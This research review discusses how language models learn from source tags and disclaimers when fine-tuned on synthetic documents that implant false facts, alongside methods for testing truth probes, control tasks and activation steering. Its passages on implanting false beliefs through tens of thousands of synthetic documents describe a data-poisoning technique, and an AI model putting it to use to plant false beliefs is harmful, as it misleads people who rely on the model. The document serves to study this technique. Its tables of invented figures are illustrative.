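Repetition might also hide a difference. Training included each tagged definition ten times in the second stage, but 40,000 documents in support of each false fact. Scores on direct questions were already close to the maximum for many facts, so a better source could raise them only slightly. A preference for credible names might be visible only if training used a few hundred documents per fact instead.

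The effect could also be too small to detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged over 20 runs and described the difference between tags as small. Slocum and colleagues had at most 24 facts, and some were far easier to implant than others.

The information about the source also appeared in different places. The tag came first in a short definition, while the names were scattered through a document of several hundred words. All the synthetic documents also opened with the same marker, whichever names they contained. Slocum and colleagues added it to keep the model from bringing up the false facts in unrelated conversations. If a model uses the start of a document to determine how it learns from the rest, the marker gave it the same cue in every version.

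The position of the label is a less convincing explanation on its own, because the disclaimers came at the top and still had little effect on plausible claims. This result fits better with the need for a record, because the model had learned the meaning of "false" in pre-training but nothing in its fine-tuning data rewarded it for acting on a disclaimer. No one has tested any of these explanations.

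### Facts that a model can build on

Prior knowledge can also help a model learn something new, but some of it helps more than the rest. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* tests which known facts a model can build on. The researchers took a relation that a model had learned in pre-training, such as which continent each place belongs to, and gave every answer an arbitrary new label, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on sentences that connect places to animals, such as Paris to the crab, without mentioning continents, and asked it about places left out of the fine-tuning, such as Munich.

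The sentences described emblems in an invented novel so that they would not contradict what the model had learned about the real world. Every model learned its training examples perfectly. A network with random weights could do the same, but it would have to guess whether "crab" goes with Munich. Only a model that already groups Munich with Paris can do better.

The researchers wanted to predict which relations would carry over in this way. Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations at the end of the place name. They scored it on names that it had not been trained on. They also measured recall, which is how often the model itself chose the right original answer. Across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, these measures correlated with success on the new labels as follows:

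| Predictor | Correlation with success, range over the models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, with all controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The analysis controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occur in a large collection of pre-training text. The result did not depend on using animals as labels. With labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and events, the correlation in the tested model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

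The fine-tuned models' errors also suggest that they build on whatever structure the probe can read, including where it is wrong. When a model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, the researchers checked whether "Asia" was among the probe's top three answers for Munich. The wrong answer was in the probe's top three for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was in the original model's top three for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

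These are correlations, and the researchers did not vary how readable a relation was while holding everything else fixed. They also did not run the probe on an untrained network, which would show how much the probe can read from the names alone. For example, a person's name often suggests their nationality. The researchers did exclude two relations about spelling for this reason.

Each relation needed at least five answers, so none had just "true" and "false". But the design suggests how pre-training could help with define tags. If truth is linearly readable in a model, the model might extend a random label for true statements to new statements as easily as it extends "crab" from Paris to Munich.

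Facts probably become usable in this way because pre-training presents them in many forms. In an earlier paper in their series, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models memorised the biographies, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but answered almost none of the test questions correctly. Even a model with about 7,000 weights per person, trained on each person's biography 1,350 times, did no better. Accuracy on the test questions improved when the pre-training data contained varied versions of the biographies.

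*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical account of a similar failure. In its simplified network, fine-tuning has to cover enough of the patterns in which pre-training expressed the stored facts, though it doesn't have to revisit every fact. If the number of fine-tuning examples multiplied by the number of times each fact appeared in pre-training is too small compared with the number of patterns, the network can fail to answer questions about facts it has stored.

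### Using a new fact together with an old one

Answering a question about what bgn did requires combining a new fact, that bgn is Darwin, with an old one, that Darwin was a scientist. Feng and colleagues call the parts of a network that make this possible "extractive structures". In their account, some parts store the new fact, others look it up when a question comes, and others turn it into an answer. Fine-tuning has to change only the parts that store the fact, but the other parts must already be in place and must fit the way training stores new facts.

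Their experiments with invented verbs suggest that a model acquires these parts when it trains on the implications of facts it has already stored. In their transfer of weights, the control had mostly memorised its answers, since it failed on a new assignment of people to cities but reproduced the original answers almost perfectly, with an average rank of 0.43. The weights that had worked on the new assignment had a worse average rank of 3.30 on the original one.

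Feng and colleagues also compared two kinds of new fact. "John Doe lives in Tokyo" supplies the first step towards the language of John Doe's city. "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" supplies the second step towards the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They ran their test of which layers store a usable fact on both kinds. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best:

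| Layers that could change | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

A fact stored in the later layers could not serve as a first step, because the layers that would have used it had already run, and a fact stored in the earlier layers was of little use as a second step. A definition such as "bgn Darwin" is a first step, so if the same pattern holds for aliases, a model would need to store it in the earlier layers to answer questions about Darwin's life.

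All of this concerns pre-trained models, and the experiments with invented verbs only imitate what might happen during pre-training. Those experiments also didn't explain why models that trained on the implications before the facts still did slightly better than expected on new people, so there may be another way to learn the same ability. For a network trained from scratch on the number task, the first stage would have to build all the necessary parts, including the one that maps 42 to a list of numbers.

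### What is true and what sounds true

The original Llama's predictions were a good guide to which false facts would take hold, but these predictions reflect how plausible a statement sounds as well as whether it is true. The claim about Roman concrete, for example, sounds plausible but is false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* examines whether models learn to distinguish truth from plausibility as pre-training goes on.

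The researchers tested copies of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models, saved at many points during pre-training. Each prompt contained example statements labelled "True" or "False", and the true ones sounded true while the false ones sounded false. The model had to label a new statement whose truth did not match how it sounded. One set of 287 statements contained surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper. Another set of 277 tested common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

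The models moved back and forth during training between answering according to what was true and according to what sounded true, rather than improving steadily. Similar reversals appeared on other tasks. The most dramatic was in arithmetic, where the answers to the examples were 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either continue the series or do the sum. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

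Measurement noise is unlikely to have caused the reversals. The same models were stable on ten ordinary datasets, and the reversals remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones. One more training step changed almost nothing, so the models were not fluctuating from step to step. In the arithmetic task, averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but did not remove them.

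The researchers suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text affects which one it uses. They found some evidence for this in the arithmetic task, where the model settled into one way of answering when they continued pre-training on text chosen to favour it, but kept swinging between the two when they chose the text at random. They did not repeat this experiment with the statements about truth.

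A model that answers wrongly in the truth test may still know the fact. The examples fit two rules equally well, so a model that has learned that frogs are amphibians could still follow the wrong one. Sometimes the model uses its knowledge of the facts, and sometimes it follows the easier rule. The reversals didn't happen on every dataset at once. Copies of a model that did well on one dataset often did badly on another of the same type, although this was less common in larger models.

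This makes a result from Pythia-6.9B harder to interpret. A probe for truth improved fairly steadily over that model's pre-training, but the false statements in the test probably rarely sounded more likely than the true ones, so the probe could have improved by tracking plausibility.

The ability to absorb new facts varied in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned copies saved at different points in pre-training on distances between an unnamed city and other cities, then asked which city it was. Some copies could name it and others couldn't, with no steady trend over pre-training. Each tag experiment on a pre-trained model started from a single copy, so the strength of the tag effect might also depend on when pre-training stopped.

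## Controls that separate learned associations from prior knowledge

When a pre-trained model learns more from one tag than from another, several kinds of prior knowledge could be responsible, and no single control removes them all. The controls in the tag experiments each deal with a different rival explanation:

| Rival explanation | Control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model already understood the marker | Random strings as tags, redrawn for every run | It used known facts, or a general distinction between true and false |
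| The strings themselves make a difference | Tags that carry no information (α = 0.5) | It used prior knowledge to work out which tag was reliable |
| The model memorised the answers about an alias | New aliases that have definitions but no questions | It knew the person behind the alias |
| The model knew the relevant facts | A task about arbitrary symbols, such as the number lists | It used general skills from pre-training, such as matching two copies of a symbol |
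| Pre-training helped in some way | A network with random weights | Pre-trained models learn from tags in a different way |

Redrawing the strings matters because even a random string may carry meaning from pre-training. An ordinary tokenizer splits six random letters into fragments, and a fragment such as "un" may already have a learned meaning. Over many runs the effects of these meanings should cancel out, and the uninformative tags show whether they did.

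The other controls in the table can't show how much pre-training helped without an untrained network for comparison. But an untrained network lacks everything pre-training provides, so the comparison can't show which part helped. If the untrained network learns less from the tags than a pre-trained model does, it could be missing facts, word meanings, general skills or just weights that are easier to train.

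When labels are arbitrary, a model can't already know them, but it may still know about the things they stand for. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* used arbitrary labels to measure how well a model builds on this prior knowledge, rather than to exclude it. The paper's main correlation stayed essentially the same with new random labels and training seeds.

### The missing comparison

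To measure what pre-training adds, one would train a network on the number lists, which contain no facts, starting from either pre-trained or random weights and using either informative or uninformative tags. Both networks would have the same architecture, data and tokenizer.

The number task gives each alias and tag a single token, but a pre-trained model has learned vectors only for its existing tokens. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, had a similar problem when they moved small networks between tasks with different symbols. They reset every token's vector to the average of the pre-trained vectors. For the tag task, one could add new tokens for the tags, the aliases and even the hundred numbers to the vocabularies of both the pre-trained and untrained networks. Neither network would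 then have learned anything about the token for 42 before training on the task.

One of two tags, A or B, introduces each definition. With informative tags, A introduces only consistent definitions in the first stage, and B only inconsistent ones. With uninformative tags, half the definitions with each tag are consistent. The total number of consistent definitions is the same in both cases, so only the link between tag and consistency changes.

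The *tag gap* is the accuracy on new aliases with tag A minus the accuracy on new aliases with tag B, measured after the second stage. The table shows how the results might look. All the numbers are invented:

| Starting weights | Tags | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | Tag gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Informative | 74% | 64% | 10 points |
| Pre-trained | Uninformative | 69% | 68% | 1 point |
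| Random | Informative | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| Random | Uninformative | 58% | 58% | 0 points |

The effect of the tags' record is the informative gap minus the uninformative gap. In this example it is 10 − 1 = 9 points for the pre-trained network and 4 − 0 = 4 points for the untrained one. The *difference between gaps* is what pre-training adds to the tag effect:

(10 − 1) − (4 − 0) = 5 points

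Comparing the raw accuracies would be misleading. With tag A, the pre-trained network is 14 points more accurate than the untrained one (74% against 60%), but it is also 8 points more accurate with tag B, so most of its lead with tag A has nothing to do with the tags.

If the experimenter randomly assigns the two strings to roles A and B, the uninformative gap should average zero from either starting point. Measuring it is still useful because a gap that stayed above zero over many runs would reveal a flaw in the data or the code, and the variation between runs shows how large a gap can arise by chance.

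The number of runs the comparison needs depends on that variation. Suppose the tag gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, another invented figure. The difference between gaps combines four averages, so with *n* runs in each of the four conditions its standard error is √(4 × 5²/*n*). With 10 runs per condition, the standard error is 3.2 points, and a true difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 50 runs per condition, it is 1.4 points. That requires 200 runs in total, or about 600 graphics-processor hours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues estimate that their whole project took about 20,000.

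### Matching the networks before the second stage

A pre-trained network might learn the number task much faster than an untrained one, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Networks trained from scratch stopped using definitions once they had enough questions to reach 99% accuracy without them. If a pre-trained network reached that accuracy without definitions after 12 questions per alias, its tag gap might disappear, and pre-training would seem to prevent the effect. If instead the untrained network had barely learned to search a list by the end of the first stage, it would have no gap, and pre-training would seem necessary.

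The two networks should therefore perform similarly on the first stage before they enter the second. The best measure is accuracy on held-out questions about aliases that have no definition, because it reflects how well a network has learned the task without including the benefit of definitions, which the experiment is meant to test. The experiment with famous people includes such aliases. The original number task defines every alias, but adding some without definitions would be easy.

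Matching the networks on first-stage accuracy can leave them with unequal exposure to the tags. If the pre-trained network reaches 75% accuracy after 20 passes and the untrained one after 80, the untrained network has had four times as much exposure. Stopping both after the same number of passes would equalise exposure but not performance. It would be better to save copies of both networks throughout the first stage, run the second stage from each copy, and plot the tag gap against first-stage accuracy. If the pre-trained network had a larger gap at every level of accuracy, despite less exposure to the tags, that would be convincing evidence that pre-training helps with the tags and not only with the lists.

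The comparison should also cover several network sizes, since the tag effect grew with size in pre-trained models. A null result from a single small size would be weak evidence that larger networks also lack the effect.

### Knowledge or a better starting point

If the pre-trained network still has the larger tag gap after matching, the cause could be its knowledge or the scale of its weights. Pre-training changes both, and some scales make a network easier to train regardless of what it has learned.

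Shuffling a trained model's weights can separate learned associations from prior knowledge. If four weights in a matrix are 0.9, −0.1, 0.0 and −0.8, a shuffled version might be −0.1, −0.8, 0.9 and 0.0. The mean and spread stay the same, but whatever the arrangement encoded is lost. A similar control replaces the trained weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance.

The scale of the initial weights can account for a substantial part of the benefit of pre-training. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) pre-trained networks on simple artificial tasks, then drew random weights that kept only the means and standard deviations of the trained ones. On two language tasks, starting from these random weights recovered on average 39% of the benefit of pre-training on natural text.

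The advantage of pre-trained weights over random weights with the same statistics depends on the task. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) compared the two in GPT-2. With the random weights, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 56.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but only from 38.4% to 37.4% on ListOps, a test with nested operations on lists, and from 98.0% to 97.2% on handwritten digits. The difference on the number-list task could be similar to any of these.

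Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues ran the test on small transformers pre-trained on meaningless sequences, such as nested brackets. They scored each altered network on a scale where 0 is a random start and 1 is the intact pre-trained weights. Shuffling the weights was very damaging for addition and for finding an item in a long sequence, but it kept part of the benefit for sorting and language modelling. The same scale would suit the tag task. If, to use invented numbers again, the tag effect were 4 points from random weights, 6 from shuffled weights and 9 from intact ones, the shuffled start would score (6 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.4. The size of the weights would then explain two-fifths of the advantage from pre-training.

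Their results also give a reason not to read too much into a failure. A network pre-trained to repeat its input found the hidden item only 18.8% of the time. When they kept its attention weights and replaced the rest with random ones, the figure rose to 99.0%. The network already had the useful structure, but other weights interfered with it. A pre-trained network with a small tag gap might likewise contain something useful that fine-tuning fails to bring out.

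Shuffling destroys both factual knowledge and general skills, so it can't show which of them mattered. Pre-training on meaningless data can separate them, because it teaches skills without teaching facts or the difference between true and false. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefits of such training depend on the precise arrangement of the weights. Accuracy dropped quickly as the researchers added noise to the weights, and training a network directly for sharper attention did not reproduce the gains. For multiplication, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues found meaningless data more useful than ordinary web text.

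A network pre-trained in this way would make a good third starting point. If its tag gap matched that of a network pre-trained on text, the advantage of pre-training would not depend on facts or a prior notion of truth.

The details of the data would matter, though. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to track a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. This early phase used as little as 1% of the training tokens and improved scores on a test of multi-step questions by up to 3.9 points. Models trained on a queue instead, where the first item in is the first out, predicted text with about the same error as the stack-trained models, but did worse on the questions than models with no early phase. On an artificial test of multi-step reasoning, models with shuffled weights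 or random weights with matched statistics did significantly worse than models with intact weights.

The stack and the queue suggest a sharper test of whether a prior notion of truth helps with tags. One could pre-train two networks on the same facts and the same share of false statements, but group the false statements in one network's training text and scatter them in the other's. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' account, only the grouped text rewards a network for tracking truth. If both networks recalled the facts equally well but the one trained on grouped errors later had a larger tag gap, the advantage would probably come from the distinction between true and false. Such training is feasible, since small transformers have already learned from pairs of CounterFact statements.

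Testing copies of a model saved during pre-training would provide evidence with less compute. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-6.9B had learned almost none of the facts that Ravfogel and colleagues tested. If the tag gap on the number task had already grown by then, factual knowledge could hardly explain it. If the gap grew later, the result would be harder to interpret, because grammar, factual knowledge and the truth direction all improve over the same period. Testing several neighbouring copies would also help, because *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that abilities can appear and disappear between them.

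### When the probe learns the task

All these comparisons measure models' answers, whereas claims about a truth direction rest on linear probes. A probe is a trained classifier, so it may succeed because the model has separated true from false, or because the probe has learned to do so from other information in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell whether a probe uses what a model learned in pre-training or learns the task itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early pre-trained language model. They then trained probes on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. No model could have learned these labels in pre-training, so a probe that predicts them must be recognising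 words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe seemed slightly better on parts of speech, but it could have reached that score almost entirely by memorising words.

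They also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's own word vectors:

| Activations | Linear probe accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on a network that has learned nothing about context, but its higher selectivity suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words.

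A control task for truth needs random labels that a probe could still learn to predict for new statements. If every statement gets its own random label, no probe can do this, however much it can memorise. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of probes that sort a model's activations into three classes, and average accuracy across 13 models fell to 33.2%, almost exactly chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also found that control probes stayed at the baseline when it shuffled labels across whole sequences. Such results show that the test data did not leak into training, but not that the probe detects the intended property, because a probe that relied on wording would also fall to chance. A better control would give each attribute a fixed random label, so that every statement ending in "Paris" counts as true and every statement ending in "Rome" as false.

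A control can also test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a text. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

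In the tag experiment, a probe for consistency might use only the tag. The equivalent control would shuffle the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent" among definitions with the same tag. This is impossible when tags are perfectly reliable, because all the definitions with a given tag have the same label. When tags are 90% reliable, each tag introduces both consistent and inconsistent definitions, and a probe that separates the two among definitions with the same tag must use more than the tag.

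*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make control tasks unlike natural language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe, contrary to the method's assumption. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes a property. It is better to treat it as evidence against memorisation and to test other explanations separately.

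### Probes on untrained networks

The most direct check on a truth probe is to run it on an untrained network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for true and false statements about animals. They used 70% of the statements for training and 30% for testing. The probes had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights, and all four reached 1.0 with the pre-trained weights.

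Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of pre-training. Their comparison of a trained network with an untrained one shows that the probes could not create the direction themselves, but it can't show that training on general text is necessary. Testing whether general text is necessary requires a network trained on something else. The networks of Ravfogel and colleagues also started without a truth direction, and they formed one after training only on short sequences of symbols.

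The kind of random network matters as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features that are each active on only a few tokens. A language model describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. They compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

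| Version | How well descriptions predicted the features |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | Well |
| Saved before the first training step | Similar to the trained model in many cases |
| New random weights with the trained means and variances | Similar to the trained model in many cases |
| The same, but with the trained token vectors | Similar to the trained model in many cases |
| Trained, but with random noise as input | Near chance |

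In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest model the random versions scored lower. On the other measures, random networks with the trained means and variances tended to resemble the trained model more than the untrained copy did. They are therefore the stricter baseline, which a truth probe should also have to beat.

Features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few and, unlike those in the trained model, did not become more abstract in later layers. A feature with a convincing label such as "false claims" would therefore need a further check that it doesn't just respond to a word like "hoax".

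### New topics and new wording

A probe can also score well because the wording of the statements gives the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much the text alone reveals by training classifiers on short strings of letters and words, without a language model. The accuracy of these classifiers, which Garg calls the floor, was near chance for most collections of true and false statements, but 99% for statements that one number is larger than another. A probe that scores 99% on those comparisons therefore provides no evidence about the model.

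Transfer to a new topic is a much better test, because clues in the wording rarely carry over. When Garg trained the text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%. Published probes on two Llama 2 models scored 97% in the same test. With 100% as the maximum score, the probes achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the text classifier.

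Negation and reversal are harder tests. In the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 7% on statements that one number is *smaller*. A score so far below chance means the probe had learned a systematic pattern other than truth, perhaps whether the first number was larger. Similarly, a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" might only detect that Paris and France belong together, and would then call "Paris is not in France" true.

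Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. Results varied by model, with the probes doing better than chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors, and larger models don't always do better. In the published results that Garg collected, a probe trained on cities scored 75% on negated statements in Llama-2-13B but 37% in Llama-2-70B.

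To test transfer in a network trained from scratch on tags, one could train a probe on definitions of numbers and test it on a second task, such as definitions of colours or shapes with the same tags. If the probe worked on both, the network would have learned something more general than which numbers fit which aliases.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes must label every statement true or false. This hides a possible error, in which a probe detects whether a statement is familiar and labels everything else false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements that a model has no basis for judging, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," in which both names are invented.

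The study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some invented statements. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when they had the option of giving no verdict. A probe with three classes performed better and generalized better to new topics. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 if both lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent.

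Invented names are an imperfect control because they look unfamiliar. A probe could put a statement about "Staakess" in the third class because the name never appeared in training, without registering anything about the statement's truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are only substitutes for what a model doesn't know.

The tag experiments could avoid this problem because every alias in them is a random string. In the second stage, the network trains on the definition "abc 17" but on no answers about abc, so its data neither support nor contradict it. The first-stage aliases look just as strange, but their definitions agree or conflict with the answers. If a probe for consistency classified every new definition with the reliable tag as true, it would be detecting the definition's source instead of its agreement with the data.

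### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the model's answers change. This test needs its own control, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the model's output.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped each statement just before the part that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the activations one way along the truth direction and then the other, and recorded the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is:

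(change for "Latvia" when pushed forwards − change when pushed backwards) − (the same difference for the random ending)

Like the difference between gaps, this subtraction cancels out a push that makes all endings more likely. The effect sizes here are the result divided by the variation that the statistical model left unexplained, pooled over 48 combinations of models and datasets. The direction from the paper's own probe had an effect of 0.439, and the simpler difference between the average activations for true and false statements had an effect of 0.155. A third direction had an effect of 0.411 even though its probe did not carry over well to new topics, so a direction can influence the output without being a general truth direction.

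The measure behind these figures has two weaknesses. It ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct endings less likely would score just as high. It also compares the correct ending with a random one, so a direction that raised the probability of every country's name would favour "Latvia" over a random string of tokens. Comparing "Latvia" with "Ecuador" would be a stricter test of truth.

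Researchers can also remove a direction and see whether an ability disappears. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information carried along it. The model may carry the same information along other directions, which a newly trained probe could find.

With this precaution, removing a pre-trained model's truth direction could test whether the model learns the tags by attaching them to that direction. One would remove the direction throughout the first stage, train new probes to check whether truth can still be read, and remove any further directions they find. As a control, one would remove the same number of random directions from a second copy of the model. If the tag gap shrank only in the copy without its truth directions, the model had been relying on them. If the gap stayed the same in both copies, the model could learn the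 tags without those directions, as a network with random weights has to.
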